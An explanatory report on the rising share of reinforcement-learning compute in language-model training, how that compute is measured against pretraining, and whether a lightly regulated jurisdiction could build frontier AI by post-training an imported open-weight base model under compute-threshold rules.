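# The growth of reinforcement-learning compute, and whether a regulatory haven could build frontier AI on an imported base model

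## What are pretraining, post-training and a regulatory haven?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that developers train in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Developers call most of the later training post-training, and it teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and operate software. Until about 2024, pretraining took nearly all the computing power, so governments that wanted to monitor the most capable AI based their rules on it. Since then, developers have put a fast-growing amount of computing power into reinforcement learning (RL), a part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A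 country with light regulation might therefore import a model pretrained elsewhere, do only the later training itself, and end up with AI as capable as any.

### From raw text to a finished model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also gives the timings, which most developers don't publish. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

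Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) from web pages, academic papers and code repositories. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. This took about 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. The result was a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge. But it is a poor assistant, because a document containing a question can continue in many ways besides answering it.

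Continued pretraining is the same training on less text, chosen more carefully. The Olmo team calls its version midtraining and used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, in two parallel runs, then merged the results. This took a day and a half and raised the model's average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 48 to 70. A further day of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model could handle at once to about 65,000 tokens, but lowered the mathematics average to 61. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining text, so the base model had already been trained on much of what post-training would require.

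Whether midtraining counts as pretraining or post-training is partly a matter of convention. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) treats it as a separate stage between the base model and post-training. In a short test in that paper, a midtrained model kept a lead of about two points on a software-repair benchmark through 20 steps of RL, but one run of that length isn't enough to establish that midtraining increases the gains from RL. Strictly speaking, post-training starts after midtraining, but some developers include continued pretraining in their post-training figures, which can make it hard to compare companies.

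Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, these responses contained long written-out chains of thought. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the tokens now come from these responses, so it learns to answer as the examples do. The Olmo 3 team then trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses, a step called preference tuning, and finished with about five days of RL. The model's score on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 66 after fine-tuning to 71 after preference tuning and 72.5 after RL.

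Later the team continued the RL for another 21 days on 224 chips, using about 12% as many chip-days as the main pretraining run, and the score reached 78. In that time, the score on a test of precise instruction-following rose from 48 to 68. Most other scores barely moved, and one chat benchmark score fell by five points. The team stopped because it ran out of compute, before performance had fully levelled off.

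A finished product also needs parts such as content filters, a user interface and access to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. For example, the coding-tool company Cursor took the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 as its base, continued the pretraining on mostly code, and then ran RL on a large scale, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

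### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is to repair a function that mishandles leap years. The training software draws this task from a pool, and the current model writes eight solutions, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its tokens with some randomness. A grader then scores each rollout. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one that runs the code against test cases in a sealed-off environment and gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. If only attempts 2, 5 and 7 pass, the group's average reward is 3/8, or 0.375.

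Next comes the comparison with that average. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, define the advantage of attempt *i* in a group of *n* as its reward minus the group's mean:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

| Attempts | Tests | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7 | all pass | 1 | +0.625 | the model becomes likelier to write this |
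| 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 | at least one fails | 0 | −0.375 | the model becomes less likely to write this |

Finally, the software updates the weights to make the tokens in attempts 2, 5 and 7 more likely and those in the other five less likely. The changes are in proportion to the advantage, with a limit on how much any one step can count. Every token in an attempt shares the credit or the blame, so a clumsy passage in a solution that worked is reinforced along with the rest.

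If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +0.875, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. With pass-or-fail rewards, RL can therefore only work on tasks that the model already solves sometimes, which is one reason to expect the starting model to matter.

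Many recipes also divide each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, which would turn the numbers above into roughly +1.29 and −0.77. Cursor's team left this step out because, when all attempts are equally correct, it inflates trivial differences between them. Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of handling it and found that they performed similarly. Recipes differ more in how they grade answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) favors automatic correctness checks over a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers are good, because that network's errors could swamp the signal. Cursor's grader also checks whether the code is succinct and follows good engineering practice.

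Khatri and colleagues typically based each update on 48 tasks with 16 attempts each, and their longest run took 7,400 steps. Some of their chips only generated rollouts, while the others computed the updates and sent back the new weights. Much of an RL run therefore consists of running the model, as a company does when it serves customers.

### FLOP, active parameters and open weights

The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one elementary calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute with a common rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For the main Olmo 3 run, which trained 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens, this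 gives about 10²⁴ FLOP.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the compute per token depends on the active parameters, the ones that take part in processing that token, rather than on the total. Many of the model's layers consist of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Processing a token therefore takes about as much compute as in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which uses all its parameters for every token, although Kimi K2.5 is more than thirty times larger. The chips running Kimi K2.5 still have to hold all its parameters in memory. The design is also common among small models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active.

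Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, subject to a licence. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. Ettinger and colleagues separate open-weight models from fully open ones like their own, whose developers also publish the training data and the intermediate versions. The difference matters to anyone who wants a base model to build on, because a developer can release the finished model and hold back the base, as happened with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot recall them. An imported base is one that a different developer, or a developer in a different place, trains further, and getting one may take no more than a download.

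### What a haven is, and what it might host

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that permits AI development that other jurisdictions restrict. The term includes countries that have not written a rule against it, as well as those that try to attract developers.

The comparison with tax havens is old for this field. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, added ships, whose owners register them in Panama or Liberia to escape safety rules and taxes, and argued that software will be even harder to pin down because ships are large and trackable. Nussbaum imagined a firm with a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm licensed from Ireland and a leased data centre in Brazil. That firm uses an existing model to produce election disinformation, and a haven that suits it may be no use to a firm trying to build a better model.

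A haven could host any of three activities. The first is pretraining, which takes trillions of tokens of text and a very large cluster of chips running for weeks or months. The second is heavy post-training, meaning large-scale RL on an imported base model, plus any fine-tuning or continued pretraining that goes with it. This takes the base model's weights, many chips, and a large stock of tasks with reliable graders. The third is serving a finished model, which takes the model's weights and enough chips to answer customers, who may live anywhere.

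Warnings about developers leaving for places with laxer rules have mostly not distinguished between these. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cautioned that strict rules could be counterproductive if companies moved their activities elsewhere. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) noted that a company can send its workloads abroad without moving itself. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) treats the risk of companies leaving as one side of a trade-off, with a patchwork of incompatible national rules on the other. It describes a game with three moves: a government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders.

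*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is skeptical of the threat, which it presents as part of industry's case against oversight. It points out that China, supposedly unregulated, held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for about six months for a security assessment. The delay affected a product launch, so it is weak evidence about where a company could train a model, but it is still a good reason to check a supposed haven's rules before calling it a haven.

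### Why pretraining became the regulated event

Pretraining was the part of AI development that outsiders could see. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained why compute was a useful target for regulation. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so they are hard to hide. A government can deny someone chips far more easily than data or algorithms, which people can copy freely. Compute is also simple to measure, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that later stages such as fine-tuning also make a model more capable, and that some unforeseen, cheap enhancement might drastically change its abilities. But those stages typically needed much less compute than pretraining, so a regulator who watched compute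 would see much less of them.

Cost further limited who could train frontier models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in chip time alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described frontier training as something that only a few companies could do, and only once or twice a year. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, let regulators guess roughly how capable the next model would be. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, calls this arrangement the pretraining paradigm and warns that nearly every major frontier AI rule relies on it.

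Heim and Koessler recommended that thresholds count only pretraining compute. They argued that the scaling laws described only pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and that re-measuring a model's compute each time one of its many users fine-tuned it was impractical. They acknowledged that later training could improve capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, by the estimates they cited, but thought that tests of the finished model should detect the improvement.

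The argument was sound for the fine-tuning of its day, but it fits heavy RL much less well. The 1% figure described early models, and RL compute has since grown quickly. Epoch AI infers from an OpenAI chart that the company's o3 model used ten times as much RL compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. The worry about re-measurement is also weaker, because a very large RL run is a single planned job at a well-funded developer, much like pretraining.

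Such runs may still be subject to oversight. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that rapid growth in the compute used to run models for customers would undermine thresholds based on training compute, but that the effects are more ambiguous for compute used to run models during training, which includes RL rollouts. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls current compute governance "a governance of training", and RL is training. Whether a given law counts RL compute depends on its wording, and the EU's AI Act suggests that later stages of training should count.

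### The question, and three meanings of "frontier-level"

Could a haven reach frontier-level capability by importing a base model and doing only the later training? If it did, would present rules cover it? The answers depend heavily on what "frontier-level" means. The term means matching the best existing models, but it doesn't specify which capabilities or which models to compare.

"Frontier" can refer to a single field. Cursor's team calls Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model" because its scores on software benchmarks are comparable to those of the best systems. Those benchmarks don't measure how well it understands medicine or law.

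Regulators more often mean capability across many fields. The definition Caputo quotes covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Outsiders can test only publicly available models, so for them this has to mean the best of those.

The most demanding sense of "frontier AI" includes models that laboratories have built but not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. Companies also use models internally that outsiders know very little about. A haven could match every public model and still be behind these, and nobody outside the laboratories could tell by how much.

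## How much compute goes into reinforcement learning compared with pretraining?

Published figures for reinforcement-learning compute range from less than 0.01% of pretraining compute, for Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning model, to more than 100%, for Cursor's Composer 1.5. The range is wide partly because the runs really differ, and partly because people count different things and use different units.

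### Counting the FLOP

When a token passes through a network, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. Together these give the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token:

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion active parameters and a main pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

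In RL, the model has to write the tokens before it can train on them. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6:

RL FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, which comes to 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model both generates and is trained on. The paper raises this to 10 for recipes that keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, because the copy must also process every token.

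Pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the developer then runs 500 steps of RL, with 50 tasks per step, 16 attempts per task and 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates 2 billion tokens. Generating them takes 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and training on them takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2.7% of the pretraining compute.

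RL's share of total training compute is 2.6%, slightly lower than its ratio to pretraining compute. The gap between the two measures widens as RL grows. If RL takes as much compute as pretraining, the ratio is 100% but the share is 50%. Developers usually quote the ratio.

### What the count can miss

The example assumes that the developer trains on everything the model writes, but developers often don't. Khatri and colleagues, for example, don't train on any group of attempts that all pass or all fail. If the developer in the example dropped half the attempts and generated twice as many to compensate, RL compute would rise from 1.6 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An outsider who knew only how many tokens the model trained on would miss the increase.

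The choice of grader can matter more. Running a test suite takes almost no compute by this measure, but a reward model has to process every attempt. A grader with 7 billion parameters would add 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to the example, nearly twice the compute of everything else in the RL run. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several kinds of grader. In the runs that earned the highest reward, weight updates took about 72% of the RL compute with simple rules as the grader and about 44% with a 7-billion-parameter model. They used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to the network, so the percentages won't carry over to a frontier run. But their recommendation that developers publish the split between rollouts, updates and grading seems right for runs of any size, because runs with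 the same total compute can involve quite different training.

Synthetic data is harder to classify. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of them came from an earlier RL-trained version of the model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That version attempted each problem several times, and the team kept only the correct answers. Generating and filtering these examples could count as RL, fine-tuning or data preparation.

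When a company fine-tunes its model on text from another company's model, the RL compute counted for its model leaves out the RL used to train the other one. A low figure therefore doesn't show that the model benefited little from RL. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on text from R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both companies then ran fairly little RL of their own.

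The ratio can also change a good deal depending on whether a developer counts continued pretraining as pretraining or post-training. After its main run, MAI-Thinking-1 had another 3.55 trillion tokens of midtraining, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer that counted this as post-training would report a post-training ratio of 12% before doing any RL.

Almost every published figure also leaves out experiments and failed runs. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their study, including 100,000 for the largest single run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over periods that ran into 2025, were 12.3% and 22.6%.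 They suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip some of this exploration by copying what works. Only MiniMax's figure fits that idea, so the evidence is weak, but such savings would matter a good deal to a newcomer in a haven.

### GPU-hours are not FLOP

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its V3 base model by RL, without any fine-tuning first. The run, which is unusually well documented, used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues give this as 3.75% of pretraining compute. That implies about 2.67 million GPU-hours of pretraining, just under the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's full training, in a passage quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). The 3.75% is therefore almost certainly a ratio of GPU-hours.

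A chip does less arithmetic in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining, because when it generates text one token at a time, it spends much of the hour waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of an H800's peak speed and RL only 5–20%, though their appendix gives 1–10% for RL. At 5–20%, R1-Zero's run would have used about 2 × 10²² to 7 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that V3's pretraining used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the RL run used about 0.6–2.4% as many FLOP as pretraining.

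Epoch AI's own estimate for R1 was far higher. Before DeepSeek published the hours, Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that R1's RL had generated about 2 trillion tokens and taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining. The arithmetic is correct, since V3 has 37 billion active parameters and 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion is about 6 × 10²³. But the published hours are too few for that much compute. R1's own training took about 80 hours on the same 512 chips, which brings the total for both models to about 142,000 GPU-hours. In that time, the chips could have performed only 5 × 10²³ FLOP at full 16-bit speed, or 10²³ at 20% of full speed. The estimate was probably at least six times too high.

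The choice of unit matters for regulation because legal thresholds are written in FLOP, while companies tend to talk about chips and money. Suppose a developer spends the same amount on pretraining and RL, but its chips run at 30% of peak speed during pretraining and 10% during RL. Pretraining would then account for three-quarters of the FLOP.

### The public record

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, most language models took about 100 times as much compute to pretrain as to post-train. An OpenAI chart shows a tenfold increase in compute from o1 to its successor, o3. Epoch AI interprets this as RL compute because the earliest version of o1 on the chart got about a quarter of a hard mathematics exam right with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which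 would be very unlikely if the chart showed total compute. The chart has no absolute scale, but Epoch AI estimates that o3 took less than three times the training compute of GPT-4, commonly put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so o3's RL and pretraining together probably took less than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's two R1 runs fit that range, since they would have cost about $280,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Amodei added that companies were working to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

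Llama-Nemotron Ultra followed in the spring. Its RL took 140,000 H100-hours, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10²³ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at a fairly high 30% of peak speed. That is less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train its base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Olmo 3's long RL run took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 12% of its pretraining chip time. The RL runs by Nvidia, DeepSeek and the Olmo team were broadly similar in size, and their ratios range from under 1% to 12% mainly because their base models used such different amounts of pretraining compute.

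The ratio can also rise at a single company without any more spending on RL. Epoch AI gives a stylised example based on GPT-4.5, with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, it argues, the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same overall performance from $20 million of pretraining, which would raise the ratio from 1% to 10%. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5, which very likely used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. A hardware shortage also limited pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, because companies could not expand it while also running experiments and serving customers.

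xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a much larger claim in July 2025. It had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to refine Grok 4's reasoning "at pretraining scale", in the words of Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that this was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. "Pretraining scale" might mean equal compute, or only a cluster of comparable size, and the statements give no FLOP. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. At the price it uses for V3, about $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, this would buy 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole model. If half the money really went on RL, xAI spent more than a thousand times what R1-Zero's hours would have cost at $2 each.

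DeepSeek scaled up reinforcement learning more slowly. Its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Based on V3's pretraining, that is at least 270,000 GPU-hours, or nearly three times the R1-Zero run.

In February 2026, Cursor released Composer 1.5. The company says it scaled RL "by over 20x" from Composer 1, using the same base model. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), citing Cursor's announcement, reports that post-training as a whole took more compute than pretraining that base. This is the clearest case of later training overtaking pretraining, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret, because the report doesn't identify the base model or give FLOP figures, and "post-training" may include more than RL. If pretraining the base took as much compute as pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Cursor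 needed just over 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training to exceed it. If it took as much as Llama 3.1 405B, Cursor needed forty times more than that.

The table separates the developers' disclosures from the estimates. The RL estimates for R1-Zero, V3.2 and Olmo 3 are converted from GPU-hours to FLOP, assuming the GPUs ran at 5–20% of peak speed.

| Date | Model | Disclosed by the developer | RL compute, estimated (FLOP) | Pretraining compute, estimated (FLOP) |
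|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 100,000 GPU-hours (3.75% of pretraining by chip time) | 2–7 × 10²² | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI o3 | ten times o1 | no separate figure | under 6 × 10²⁵, RL included |
| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours | about 10²³ (under 1%) | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Spring 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | 90 steps of 64 tasks, 8 attempts each | under 10²⁰ (under 0.01%) | over 4 × 10²³ |
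| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | ten times Grok 3; "pretraining scale" | no separate figure | about 2.5 × 10²⁶, RL included |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | post-training over 10% of pretraining cost | at least 0.5–2 × 10²³, all post-training | at least 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Dec 2025 | Olmo 3, longer RL run | 21 days on 224 chips (12% of pretraining by chip time) | 2–8 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Feb 2026 | Composer 1.5 | RL over 20 times Composer 1; post-training above 100% of pretraining | none | none |

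The table has little information about the companies that matter most. OpenAI has given a multiple for o3's RL compute but no absolute amount. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o's base model. If they are right, OpenAI's ratio of RL to pretraining compute has risen with each increase in RL, because the pretraining stayed the same, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

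OpenAI has the hardware for a very large RL run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running RL on a tenth of those chips for three months, at 10% of peak speed, would use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This calculation only illustrates the possible scale and isn't evidence that such a run took place.

For Anthropic, Amodei's remark gives dollars rather than FLOP and is nearly two years old. None of these estimates covers Google, Alibaba or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. For Z.ai and MiniMax, spending figures allow us to calculate a ceiling on RL compute. Denain and Wu's percentages imply that final runs cost Z.ai about $27 million and MiniMax about $32 million over roughly a year, though MiniMax spent a large part of its total on video models. Even if both companies had spent all of this money on RL, at $2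 per GPU-hour and 20% of peak speed, each would have reached only about 10²⁵ FLOP. Both spending figures predate the models of 2026.

### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

In May 2025 Epoch AI argued that RL compute could not keep growing as fast as it had between o1 and o3. Growing tenfold every four months means growing a thousandfold in a year, while the compute behind the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At those rates, RL's share of the total would grow about 250-fold a year, and even a thousandfold gap would close in 15 months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total, since it is part of the total. Epoch AI expected RL to reach that limit by 2026, and in September 2025 it repeated that the pace could probably not last "for much more than a year".

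The problems with the R1 estimate don't affect this argument much. If RL compute started ten times lower, it would catch up with pretraining compute only five months later.

RL compute caught up with pretraining roughly when Epoch AI forecast, though not at every company. xAI claimed RL at pretraining scale two months after the forecast, and within nine months Cursor's RL compute had passed 100% of its base model's pretraining compute. DeepSeek was still reporting a figure above 10% in December 2025. However, Epoch AI's forecast was about the largest training runs in the world, while Cursor's and DeepSeek's figures are relative to the base models they used. Only Grok 4 clearly bears on the forecast, and whether it supports the forecast depends on what xAI meant by "scale".

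It is harder to establish whether growth then slowed, because the public figures are mostly ratios and multiples, and there is no series of absolute amounts for any leading company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* calls the data on RL scaling "thin". Cursor offers the closest thing to a test. After the twentyfold jump, it said that compute had become its bottleneck, and it partnered with SpaceX to use the Colossus cluster. By Composer 2.5, Cursor was putting 85% of the model's compute into additional training and RL, so moving the remaining 15% there could have increased that part by less than a fifth. Its next step is a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. This is consistent with the forecast, because a developer that already uses most of its compute for RL needs more total compute to expand RL much further.

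A small company can still get a tenfold increase by borrowing a much larger company's cluster, but the industry as a whole can't. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the supply, since Epoch AI thinks the five with the most compute together probably use less than half of the world's total AI compute. That leaves room for perhaps one extra doubling as a group, while a thousandfold annual increase would take about ten doublings every year. The sharp slowdown in the growth of raw RL compute therefore seems close to certain, though nobody has published the numbers that would show it.

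Epoch AI also thought that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL caught up, but this had not happened by late 2026, possibly because FLOP don't fully measure how much training a developer gets. xAI said that better infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as efficient for Grok 4, and Epoch AI believes that RL has become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, the effective amount of RL training could keep growing faster than its FLOP, even when hardware limits how fast the FLOP can grow.

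There is also no reason to expect every developer's RL share to rise towards 100%. Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess, dividing fixed budgets between pretraining and RL in different ways. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best RL share rose from 5% at the smaller budgets to 32% at the larger ones. When pretraining was too short, the extra RL did not make up for the weaker start. Chess models of this size are very different from frontier systems, so the percentages are only suggestive. Still, they suggest that a developer training its own base model has to reserve part of its budget for pretraining, while one that downloads its base can put its whole training budget into later stages, as Cursor did with Composer 1.5 and as a developer in a haven presumably would.

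## What does more reinforcement-learning compute buy?

A developer that puts its whole budget into RL on a downloaded base needs to know how much each further doubling of compute will improve the model. As RL compute grows, a model's pass rate on a fixed set of tasks tends to rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. Most of the public evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers.

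### The ScaleRL curve

In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues published a formula for this S-shaped curve, along with a training recipe called ScaleRL. After a model has received an amount C of RL compute, its pass rate on problems kept out of training is:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B is the steepness of the curve, and when it is high, most of the gain comes within a few doublings of compute around C_mid.

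Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2, which is about what the team measured for ScaleRL.

| GPU-hours of RL | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36.0% | |
| 4,000 | 45.0% | 9.0 points |
| 8,000 | 54.0% | 9.0 points |
| 16,000 | 58.2% | 4.2 points |
| 32,000 | 59.5% | 1.3 points |

The last doubling costs four times as much as the one from 4,000 to 8,000 hours and adds about a seventh as much.

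The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. In the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. On Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Predicting the rest of a run from its early part lets a developer drop a poor recipe early, but it doesn't show how a different model would respond.

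Several design choices raised the ceiling. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Computing the final layer at higher precision to reduce this mismatch raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, also raised it substantially. Bigger batches and a higher limit on answer length slowed early progress but led to higher final scores. Other choices mainly affected speed. For example, letting the chips that generate attempts run continuously, without waiting for each update, got the model to roughly the same ceiling with less compute.

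These categories are tentative. When the team removed components one at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling barely changed, even without the loss function or the precision fix. The ceiling also varied by about ±0.02 across three identical runs, so small differences are weak evidence that a component matters. The components seem to compensate for one another, and a developer with an otherwise sound recipe probably loses little by getting one of them wrong.

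The ceiling is hard to measure. Shen and colleagues could not determine it because their runs stopped well short of the plateau. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which uses the same curve for a model that trains on problems it generates, treats fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs because nobody can observe the true ones. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the training tasks and the field tested. A fitted ceiling is therefore an estimate for one model, one recipe and one set of tasks, and a developer can raise it by changing any of them.

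### Dividing the compute

The formula treats compute as a single quantity, but a developer has to decide how to use it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, split the total number of rollouts into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

With 32 problems per step, about a million rollouts could be divided into 8 attempts per problem for 4,096 steps, or 512 attempts per problem for 64 steps. The team used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such allocations on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

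The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then stopped rising. Runs with few attempts improved quickly but levelled off early. On problems the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, 512 attempts worked best at the largest budgets, and raising the number to 2,048 brought no further benefit. The extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On hard problems, they helped it find rare successes, but the best number was lower because many attempts went to problems the model never solved. The number of problems per step mattered much less, as long as it was large enough to keep training stable.

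More compute also can't make up indefinitely for a small set of training problems. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500 problems, it peaked at 256 attempts, and going to 512 made the model worse on new problems because it had overfitted to the training problems.

### A large run: MiMo-V2.6

The ScaleRL and IsoCompute experiments mostly used small models and short problems. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL on much larger models that work as agents, using tools over many steps. The Pro model has 1.02 trillion parameters (42 billion active), and the Flash model has 310 billion (15 billion active). Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, and attempts averaged well over 100,000 tokens.

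During RL, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. The RL cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash, or roughly a sixth and a tenth of their estimated pretraining costs. Pretraining would have cost around $15 million for Pro, on 30 trillion tokens, and around $9 million for Flash, on 48 trillion, assuming the price of about $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI used for DeepSeek-V3.

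Flash finished seven points above Pro's starting score, so on this benchmark less than a million dollars of RL more than made up for a large difference in model size. But Pro also improved, and kept a lead of about seven points. Both scores rose fairly steadily with spending, which gives little indication of where they would level off.

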